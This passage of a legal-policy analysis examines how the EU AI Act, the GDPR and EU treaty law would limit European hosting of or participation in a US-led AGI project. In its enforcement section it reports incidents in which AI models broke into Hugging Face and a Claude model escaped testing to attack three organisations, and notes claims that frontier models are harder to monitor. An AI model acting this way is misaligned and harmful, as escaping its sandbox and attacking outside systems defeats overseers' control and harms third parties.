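Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks include cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, nuclear or biological incidents, models that escape human control, and threats to fundamental rights.

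The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. It is voluntary, and a provider that does not sign can show compliance in other ways, but most leading Western laboratories have signed. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must write a framework for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This applies throughout the model's life, including before its release.

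Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. Pistillo shows from the text of the Code that this report must describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the techniques and assets the provider plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. For a US-led AGI project, that would mean telling a foreign regulator in advance about research that the US government might classify.

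The Code requires a first report within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. An intelligence agency that discovered such a theft might prefer to watch the thief for longer before telling anyone. The duty to prevent theft should be easier to accept, because the Code requires protection at least against insiders and non-state attackers, and a government AGI project would also try to keep out the Chinese intelligence services.

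Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can lead to a fine. For an established company, 3 percent of turnover can be billions. For a new intergovernmental project with almost no sales in the previous year, the limit would be €15 million, which is tiny compared with the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost. The Commission's power to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it is a greater threat to such a project than a fine.

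### Four cases

None of the AI Act's triggers applies to a classified American model that stays in the US and that its owner uses only for defence. If the US sends the model's threat assessments to the Dutch armed forces, Article 2(3) exempts that output as long as the Dutch use it only for defence. If the Dutch forces run a copy themselves, the AI system is exempt, but it is unclear whether the model is too, mainly where a private company has sold it to them. The Act therefore leaves a defence ministry mostly free to be a customer, but this role becomes burdensome if the ministry shares the system with civilian departments.

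Suppose a data centre in the Netherlands trains the trillion-parameter model from the compute example, and nobody has yet sold or used it. Article 2(8) exempts the training, and the location of the servers does not trigger the model duties. A landlord or electricity supplier is also neither a provider nor a deployer. The AI Act therefore does not prevent a member state from hosting the project. That could change before any sale if researchers at the Dutch site began to use the model for their ordinary work, because the developer might then have put a system into service for its own use in the EU. If the project already planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission would probably also want early notice.

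The position changes when the first European customer uses the same model through an API, because the provider has then placed it on the market and must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 to 55. Its duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from the model's development, so the project would need good records of the Dutch training run. A ministry that used the model to screen job applicants would also have duties as the deployer of a high-risk system, once the postponed rules on those systems apply. Most of the work would fall on the American side, which might decide that serving Europe is not worth the effort.

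A European customer that adapts the model can become a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For this model, the limit would be 4 × 10^25 operations, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. But according to Freshfields, a customer that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must instead apply a limit of a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the US kept the size of the training run secret and the customer could not estimate it, the limit would therefore be a twelfth as high.

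The last case is a model that a developer uses only to automate AI research. If everything stays in the US, the Act almost certainly does not apply. In the EU, the model would probably not qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6), because its research is meant to produce better AI products. Article 2(8) exempts work on the model before its first use, but not the research that the model later carries out. The developer could claim that this later research is a purely internal process under recital 97. That claim is weak if the research is essential to a product that the project sells. It is weaker still for a model with systemic risk, because under the recital such models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The developer would probably have to meet the Act's obligations, though no court has decided the point.

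The AI Office might learn about a model even if it never left the US. If the project sold another model in Europe and had signed the Code, it would have to describe plans to use other AI models in developing that product further. This could reveal that the internal model existed and what it was for, though it would not give the AI Office full access to it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and before that it depended on companies' goodwill. It sought access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, The Next Web reported. Officials can now demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according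 to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

The first test came from two incidents that became public in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not say which companies received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

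The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies have since changed, and reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

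Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can rely on the testing exemption in Article 2(8), because the models were still in testing. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that may not help the Commission much, since the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models on the market to deal with risks from development as well as from use. That argument is stronger if the models were already on sale in Europe or went on sale later.

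The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies. If it adopts this reading of the incidents and the Court of Justice agrees, an AGI project that sold any frontier model in Europe might have to answer for accidents in its laboratories as well as for its products.

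Even with a favourable ruling, the AI Office would struggle to supervise a secret project. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, reports that the office has limited resources and plans to draw on a panel of scientists and outside safety firms. In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check figures such as computing use and test results. Checking a commercial laboratory's figures mainly takes staff and money, but inspectors would also need Washington's permission to check those of a classified American project.

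## How data protection law limits what Europe could contribute

The AI Act requires little of a member state that only supplies or hosts an AGI project. The GDPR can require much more, because it applies as soon as someone collects personal data, long before anyone sells a model.

### Which contributions contain personal data

Much of what Europe could offer, such as lithography machines, loans, power lines and new ways of cooling chips, involves almost no information about identifiable people beyond the names in contracts and payrolls. The GDPR would therefore matter little even if ASML equipped the whole project.

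Data protection law affects some sources of training text more than others. An American developer that scrapes European websites needs no help from a European government, though the GDPR may apply to it directly if it also offers services in the EU. A European public broadcaster that sent its archive to the US would be exporting personal data and would need a legal route for the transfer. European law does not rule out large-scale training on personal data. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

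A similar distinction applies to user logs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that people who type their own details into an American chatbot do not make a "transfer" under the GDPR, because no organisation has exported the data. A hospital that pastes in patient notes does make a transfer. In both cases the developer still needs a legal basis to train on the text.

Staff vetting files are small but sensitive. Article 10 of the GDPR allows organisations to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it, so a Dutch university could not simply forward its researchers' criminal records to an American security office. However, vetting by a state's own security service may fall outside the GDPR on national security grounds.

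Health and other public-sector records are the hardest case, and they are among the few kinds of data the project could not get without a government's cooperation.

### A health dataset, step by step

Suppose a national health agency offers the project the hospital records of ten million patients, and the project would train a model on them in Tennessee. The agency has replaced the patients' names with codes but keeps the key that matches codes to names, so for the agency the records are still personal data.

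The agency's first problem is that hospitals collected the records to treat people, and Article 5 of the GDPR prohibits reusing them for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research counts as compatible if there are safeguards, and recital 159 interprets research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. But the purpose must also be specific. A cancer model would meet that requirement more easily than a model meant to do almost any job, which comes close to having no specific purpose. If the agency can't meet these conditions, the national parliament could authorise the new use by law, if that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public health.

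The agency also needs a legal basis. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" for their official tasks, and asking ten million people for consent is impractical, so the basis would probably have to be a task laid down in national or EU law.

A private developer on the American side could invoke legitimate interests if the GDPR applies to it. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The developer must have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Weighing those rights includes considering what people reasonably expect, and few patients expect data from a hospital visit to be used to train a foreign government's AI.

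Health data needs an additional justification, because Article 9 bans its use unless an exception applies. The most likely exceptions are for research and public health, and both normally require a law with specific safeguards. The EDPB also points to a 2023 judgment that the ban covers an entire mixed dataset if it contains even one sensitive item, the items could not be separated at collection, and no exception applies. A large scrape of the web would almost certainly contain a sensitive item.

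If the agency passes all these tests, it has shown only that the training is lawful. It still needs a legal mechanism under Chapter V of the GDPR for transferring the data to Tennessee, and the available mechanisms depend on who runs the site.

| Route | If an American company runs the site | If a US government agency runs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy decision (Article 45) | Available if the company has certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework | Not available, because agencies cannot certify |
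| Binding instrument between public authorities (Article 46) | Not available | Possible, if it gives patients enforceable rights and effective remedies |
| Standard contract clauses (Article 46) | Available, after the exporter has assessed American law and practice | Possible on paper, but the agency would have to accept European courts and regulators |
| Derogations (Article 49) | For exceptional cases only | For exceptional cases only |

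An adequacy decision is a European Commission finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely. The decision for the US covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and only those under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation may join. Much of Europe's commercial data reaches the US under this decision, but it would therefore not cover a project run by the Department of Energy.

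The derogations are a poor substitute. A public body cannot rely on the explicit consent derogation when exercising its public powers. The derogation for important reasons of public interest requires an interest recognised in EU or national law, and the EDPB interprets it too narrowly to support a steady supply of records.

Under Article 48, an American court or agency's order to a European organisation to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless an international agreement supports it, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The organisation can still comply if it finds another basis in Chapter V. This gives the health agency a reason to refuse an American order while the records are in Europe, but once they are in Tennessee, the recipient has to obey American law.

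### When a trained model is itself personal data

In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. The EDPB answered that it depends on the model. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. In other models, facts about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even though the parameters contain no readable records.

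To treat such a model as anonymous, an authority needs evidence that the chance of extracting training data about a person from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Hamburg authority had taken a different view a few months earlier, arguing that language models store no personal data because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. The EDPB's position seems better supported, since researchers have extracted verbatim training text, including contact details, from language models. In July 2025 the French authority published more detailed advice on how developers should test whether personal data can be extracted from their models.

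Whether a model contains personal data affects what Europe could send to a US-led AGI project. If a model trained in the Netherlands retains patients' data, sending its weights to Tennessee is a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR, just like sending the records. Under the EDPB's opinion, an organisation that deploys another developer's non-anonymous model should also check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, and check more thoroughly where the use is riskier. A European ministry could hardly do this if the US classified the training data. If the developer made the model truly anonymous after training it unlawfully, the earlier breach would not make later use unlawful, provided that use involves no personal data.

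### Two failed agreements and a third

The EU has approved free data flows to the US three times, and the Court of Justice has struck down the first two decisions. The first was Safe Harbour, adopted in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian activist Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers from Ireland. In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court struck down Safe Harbour. It held that a foreign country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that laws giving authorities general access to the content of communications violate the essence of the right to privacy.

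The second decision, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016, and the Court struck it down in *Schrems II* (2020). This time the Court examined Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The Court found that American law did not limit such surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no independent body that could bind the intelligence services. It left the standard contract clauses valid, but exporters must check whether the recipient can honour them under local law and stop the transfer if it cannot.

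President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and led to a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans. The Commission then adopted the third decision, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The court dismissed his case in September 2025. It found the US Data Protection Review Court independent enough, because the attorney general can remove its judges only for cause and neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may interfere with their work. It also held that bulk data collection does not need approval in advance if judges can review it afterwards. But the National Law Review noted that the ruling appears to rest on American law as it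 stood in July 2023, which leaves out everything the second Trump administration had done.

Latombe appealed in October 2025. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission. The Court of Justice has since let Microsoft intervene on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026, and it might never rule on the substance, because an individual who seeks annulment has to show that the decision directly affects him, a requirement that EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses.

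### The American safeguards in late 2026

The framework remains in force, but several of the American institutions behind it have changed since 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is responsible for reviewing how the agencies carry out Biden's order and how the complaints system works. That left one member, a Republican, on a board that needs three for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

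A federal judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended his order in July. According to James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), the litigation was still going on in November 2026. The remaining member, Beth Williams, continues to publish staff reports and met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's role in the framework.

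The FTC, which enforces companies' promises under the framework, lost its legal independence on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president. EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. A month later, in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the EDPB's chair asked the Commission to examine the ruling's effect closely.

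Christakis, Propp and Swire argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the damage does not extend to the review court. The judgment limits what Congress can impose on a president, whereas the review court's independence comes from a regulation that the executive imposed on itself. The Supreme Court also left open whether Congress may protect certain other adjudicators from dismissal, and it did not disturb the existing protection for lower-ranking officers. Their reading of the judgment seems right, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a president can revoke an executive order and, as they accept, the regulation binds the executive only while it remains in force.

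Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but existing court approvals allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The main dispute over renewal is whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. Such a requirement would do nothing to protect Europeans.

Officials on both sides say the framework is safe. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that a Commission official told a conference in November that the effect of *Slaughter* was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework. The law firm Skadden also thinks repeal is unlikely, because the Commission has repeatedly defended EU-US data flows against regulators, activists and the Court (*Supreme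 Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026).

The new challenge that Schrems's lawyers were drafting in August is probably the larger threat. In Latombe's direct action, the EU courts judge the decision on the circumstances when the Commission adopted it. If Schrems goes through a national court, as he did before, the Court of Justice can also consider later events, as it established in *Schrems I*.

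### If the framework fell during the project

The Court could strike down the framework while an American contractor is halfway through a training run that includes the ten million health records sent under it. The Court allowed no grace period in 2020, so the health agency would have to stop further deliveries on the day of the judgment unless it had another route ready.

The consequences would then depend on the Court's reasons. If the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the agency could switch to standard contract clauses. These rely on European regulators and courts for supervision, so, as Christakis and colleagues point out, most other transfers could continue too. The paperwork would delay the project by some weeks. If the Court instead rejected the safeguards against surveillance, contract clauses would fail for the same reason, since a contract does not bind the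 National Security Agency. Encryption would not help much, because the contractor has to decrypt the records to train on them.

Meta's experience after *Schrems II* suggests how enforcement would go. The company switched to contract clauses and kept transferring data. In May 2023, almost three years after the judgment, the Irish authority fined it €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing European users' data in the US. The new framework took effect in July, before either deadline. An AGI project might also be able to wait for a replacement framework, but it could not predict how long that would take. Privacy Shield arrived nine months after Safe Harbour was struck down, while Privacy Shield's own replacement took three years.

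Training already completed would be harder to undo. Data protection authorities can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, and if the model has retained patients' records, such an order might in principle extend to the weights. But an authority would hesitate to demand this for a model that cost billions, and it has no practical way to enforce the order in Tennessee, so it could more realistically act against the European exporter.

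Patients could also sue. In January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a German citizen €400 because one of its websites had sent his IP address to Meta in the US without safeguards. The court applied parallel rules for EU institutions. If all ten million patients won the same amount, the health agency would owe €4 billion, though each claimant would have to prove harm.

The machines, money and electricity would keep flowing throughout.

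### Ways around the transfer rules

The project could avoid the largest data transfer by training in Europe and keeping the records there, though letting engineers view them from California would still count as a transfer. Training in Europe would not settle whether the records may be used to train the model or whether sensitive data may be included, and the model's weights could leave Europe freely only if they were anonymous.

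The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will apply a similar rule to most health records from March 2029. Approved users will be able to train algorithms on these records in secure environments for health-related research, but may take out only non-personal data.

Using an American operator creates a further problem, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the servers are. This conflicts with Article 48 of the GDPR. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court accepted that US authorities might seek access to a national health data platform hosted by Microsoft, but declined to suspend the hosting. So a European site with an American operator is a tolerable legal risk, at least in France. A European operator would reduce the risk, but the project would have to trust it with the model weights.

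The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but detailed medical records are difficult to make anonymous. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. A September 2025 judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, makes it somewhat easier to share data outside the GDPR, because coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Commission has since proposed adding a version of this rule to the GDPR. A hospital researcher with no other data might meet this test, but a project with access to US government databases and a model that is good at combining them would have a much weaker case.

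To produce synthetic records that resemble real ones, the agency must train a model on real patient records. It needs a lawful basis for that training, and the model may reproduce some of the records. Differential privacy can limit this by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that including or excluding any one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. At ε = 0.1 the probability can change by about 11 percent, and at ε = 5 by a factor of 148. A low ε protects patients well but hides rare diseases, and studying those may be the main reason to want a national dataset. The GDPR specifies no acceptable value of ε.

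A dedicated treaty is the only one of these solutions designed for a project the US government runs itself. It could serve as the binding instrument between public authorities, limit the records to named uses and prohibit sharing them with intelligence agencies. It would also have to create new remedies. The Data Protection Review Court hears complaints about signals intelligence, not about records a European ministry handed over voluntarily, and the US Privacy Act gives most foreigners no right to sue a federal agency.

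A treaty could not lower the standard of protection either, because the Court of Justice reviews international agreements against EU fundamental rights. In 2017 it blocked a passenger-data deal with Canada on those grounds. The EU and the US have concluded one broad data protection treaty, the Umbrella Agreement, which covers only law enforcement. Negotiations lasted from 2011 to 2015, and the EU did not sign until 2016, after Congress had passed a law letting Europeans sue over misuse of law enforcement records.

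## Whether a member state could join without the Union

The Union took years to conclude the Umbrella Agreement, so a German or Dutch government that wanted to join an AGI project quickly might prefer to sign its own treaty with the United States. EU law permits member states to do this on some subjects and forbids it on others.

### Which treaties a state may sign

The best argument that a government could act alone rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Taken by itself, this would let Germany call AGI a security matter and sign any agreement it liked.

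Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to cooperate loyally with the Union and to avoid anything that could jeopardise its objectives, even where they have the power to act themselves. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Sweden for proposing on its own to add a chemical to a UN treaty on pollutants while the member states were still working out a common position. Germany had lost a similar case in 2005 because it ratified river-transport agreements with eastern European countries without consulting the Commission, which already had the Council's authority to negotiate on the same subject. Germany would therefore have more freedom to join a US-led AGI project before the EU opened its own talks on the project than afterwards.

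Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests, so Germany could probably keep classified project documents from the Commission. The article also lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in arms production and trade. This second power covers the weapons and equipment on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, which includes military electronic equipment but does not mention AI.

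Article 346 is hard to apply to general-purpose technology. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish military bought for electronic warfare tests without a public tender, the Court held that equipment with similar civilian uses counts as military only if its own features show that it was specially designed or modified for military purposes. An AGI meant to do almost any job would probably fail that test unless the project built a distinct military version.

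Article 207 TFEU gives the Union sole power over commercial policy, including trade in goods and services, foreign direct investment and exports. Germany therefore could not sign MacAskill's clause cutting off AI-related trade with countries that are not in good standing, even if all those countries were outside Europe. The Union does sometimes let member states use part of this power. Its regulation on dual-use exports lets a state require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security. The Netherlands used this in 2023, after talks with Washington, to restrict exports of some of ASML's less advanced machines through a national regulation, without a treaty.

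The Union also has sole power over agreements that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. Article 3(2) TFEU now contains this principle, which comes from a 1971 judgment known as AETR, the French initials of an agreement on the working hours of international lorry crews. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had already regulated those hours itself. The Court held that the member states had thereby lost the right to make commitments to other countries on the subject, whether individually or together. (It let that particular agreement stand, because the negotiations were too far advanced to restart.)

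European governments have already had to apply this principle to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Commission signed for the whole Union, on the ground that the convention overlapped with the AI Act, and no member state signed alongside it. The US signed the same day.

An AGI treaty would mix subjects from both sides of the line:

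| Subject of the treaty | Who may sign | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint research and shared supercomputers | A member state | Article 4(3) TFEU lets states keep their own research powers alongside the Union's |
| A purely military system | A member state | National security and Article 346 |
| Personal data for a US agency | A member state, within limits | Recital 102 of the GDPR allows such agreements if they protect the data adequately and do not affect EU law |
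| A limit on civilian training runs | Probably only the Union | The AI Act's common rules |
| Terms for selling the project's models in Europe | The Union | The AI Act and commercial policy |
| An embargo on countries outside the project | The Union | Commercial policy |

The limit on training runs is the least certain of these. Germany could argue that the AI Act exempts development before a model reaches the market, so a treaty on training would regulate something the Act does not. But according to the Act's first recital, the Act prevents states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it explicitly permits them to, and Article 55 requires providers to address risks from development. The Court also gives the Union sole power in areas that Union rules already largely cover. The Union's case looks stronger, though the recital mentions only systems, not models.

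### What the Court accepts as national security

A dispute over airline passenger data once gave governments reason to think that a security purpose would put private companies' data outside EU law. After the attacks of September 2001, the US required airlines to give its border authorities access to their booking records. In May 2004 the Commission declared the American safeguards adequate, and the Council concluded an agreement with Washington. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the Court annulled them in May 2006.

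The Court found that the transfers served public security, which the data protection directive then in force did not cover, so the Union had used the wrong legal basis. It did not decide whether the deal violated passengers' privacy. It left the adequacy decision in place for four months, and the Union signed an interim agreement in October under its separate powers over police cooperation. Even an agreement that the Union negotiates itself can therefore be struck down if it relies on the wrong treaty article.

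In October 2020 the Court largely rejected the security argument in two judgments, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. The cases concerned British, French and Belgian laws that made telecommunications companies store records of customers' contacts and locations, or pass them to intelligence agencies. Several governments cited Article 4(2). According to the press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), the Court held that laws imposing such duties on companies fall under EU privacy rules even when their purpose is national security. In *Privacy International* it explained that the 2006 ruling had depended on the wording of the old directive, which excluded security work no matter who processed the data. If an intelligence agency intercepts messages itself without requiring anything of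 the companies, EU privacy rules do not apply, though national law and human rights law still do.

The Court left an exception for emergencies. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to retain everyone's records. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. A government might argue that falling behind China in AGI is such a threat. That would stretch the exception a long way, because it allows records to be kept for a limited period, and a trained model can retain what it learned indefinitely.

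This matters for "Intelsat for AGI" because private laboratories would build the models. If the Dutch defence ministry trained a model on its own intercepted messages, the GDPR would not apply. If the Dutch government ordered a telecommunications company to send its customers' records to OpenAI, the order would have to comply with EU law, whatever the contract said about security. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the Court interpreted the GDPR's security exclusion as covering state authorities' own work. The AI Act's military exemption also covers contractors. A private laboratory working for a European army could therefore be exempt from the AI Act but still have to comply with the GDPR.

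### Open Skies

The closest precedent for a member state signing alone with Washington comes from aviation. In 1992 the US began offering European governments "open skies" agreements, which gave airlines free access to all routes between the two countries. The Commission warned in November 1994 that only the Community could lawfully negotiate them. Germany still signed one in May 1996.

The Commission's first formal letter to Germany is dated three days before the treaty was signed. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2002), the second warning followed in March 1998 and the lawsuit in December. The Court ruled against Germany in November 2002, six and a half years after the first letter. Seven other states lost parallel cases on the same day.

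The Commission had argued that the Community's aviation laws were so complete that member states could no longer sign aviation agreements of their own. The Court disagreed, because those laws did not regulate foreign airlines' access to European routes. It also held that the states did not lose this power merely because their bilateral deals might distort competition. Germany was in breach only where a Community regulation already covered foreign companies, as it did for certain fares and for computerised reservation systems. A court that followed this method would examine an AGI treaty clause by clause, and might allow the clauses on hosting and research even if it rejected the embargo.

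Germany had tried to protect itself with a treaty clause saying that the Community's rules on fares would continue to apply. The Court called this "praiseworthy" but held that Germany had no authority to make the commitment, even if it was entirely compatible with Community law. A clause promising to respect the AI Act would therefore not make an AGI treaty lawful if the treaty covered a subject reserved to the Union.

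Germany also lost over a clause that let the US refuse airlines designated by Germany but not owned by Germans. The clause discriminated against companies from other member states that had set up in Germany. An AGI treaty could easily repeat the mistake. Forethought's draft would give members the right to buy frontier chips, and if only German-owned firms benefited from Germany's membership, a French-owned laboratory in Munich would have good grounds to complain.

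The states were slow to act on the judgment. In July 2004 the Commission was still preparing formal letters telling the eight losing states to end or renegotiate the illegal parts of their agreements, according to FlightGlobal's *Commission demands termination of illegal agreements struck by EU states with USA*. Agence Europe's *Infringement proceedings and agreements are criticised* (2004) reports that the Commission called on 20 states in all to denounce their agreements. The Netherlands, which had supported Germany in court, lost its own case on 24 April 2007, according to Agence Europe's *Bilateral air transport agreement between Netherlands and US infringes Community law* (2007). The next day the EU governments adopted the Council of the European Union's *Decision 2007/339/EC* (2007), which approved the signing of a joint agreement with the US to replace the bilateral ones.

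By then Germany had benefited from its agreement for eleven years, and the Court had not fined any of the states. A government that cared only about the next few years might find this encouraging.

### Visa memoranda and bank data

In February 2008 the Czech Republic signed a memorandum with the US in the hope of visa-free travel for its citizens. In return, the US wanted more information about travellers. According to Brunsden (2008), the Commission considered legal action because the deal might interfere with its power to negotiate on visas for the Schengen border-free zone and conflict with existing EU law. The Czech Government's *Memorandum of Understanding* only takes note of the country's obligations under EU law.

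Other governments were annoyed too. Slovenia's interior minister, whose country then held the Council presidency, said that most EU states wanted a common strategy, according to Radio Prague International's *EU criticizes Czech-U.S. visa deal*. But in March the Department of Homeland Security (2008) announced similar memoranda with Slovakia, Hungary and Lithuania. The Union adapted to these deals. In April the Council authorised the Commission to open its own talks on parts of the visa programme (EUbusiness, *US Visa Waiver Program*, 2008), and the Commission never took the Czech Republic to court. By the end of the year all four countries had visa-free travel, which Washington had offered and their voters wanted.

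An agreement with the US can run into trouble even when a member state has the power to sign it, as Belgium's agreement on bank data did. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. In April 2014, Belgium signed an agreement to implement it, and its finance ministry sends the US tax authority names, account numbers and balances every year. Many of the people affected are "accidental Americans", who were born in the US but have no other real connection with it. One of them complained in December 2020.

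The Belgian data protection authority banned the transfers in 2023, but a court annulled its decision for poor reasoning. In April 2025 the authority again found them unlawful and gave the ministry a year to make them comply. The ministry appealed, and the court has referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026) forecasts a judgment in 2027 or 2028, at least thirteen years after Belgium signed its agreement. France's highest administrative court upheld the equivalent French agreement in 2019, so the Court of Justice could rule either way.

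Article 96 of the GDPR lets agreements made before 24 May 2016 remain in force if they complied with the EU law of the time. The Belgian data protection authority refused to apply it to FATCA because it found the agreement had been unlawful from the start, according to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* (2025). An AGI treaty would be too recent to rely on Article 96. Germany might therefore have the right to sign an agreement on health data but be unable to carry it out lawfully.

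### The F-35 programme

Several EU states have joined a large American technology programme without the Union. In 2002 the Netherlands and Italy became partners in developing the F-35 fighter, promising about $800 million and $1 billion respectively. Denmark joined with a smaller contribution. All three signed memoranda with the Pentagon, and in return their companies could compete for work on the aircraft and their officials sat on its joint committees. Italy also hosts an assembly plant.

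The Commission brought no case against the member states that joined the F-35 programme. Combat aircraft are on the 1958 list, and the EU's defence procurement directive exempts purchases made under the special rules of an agreement with a non-EU country. The programme therefore shows that a member state can be a paying partner, host, supplier and customer at once, as long as the product is a weapon.

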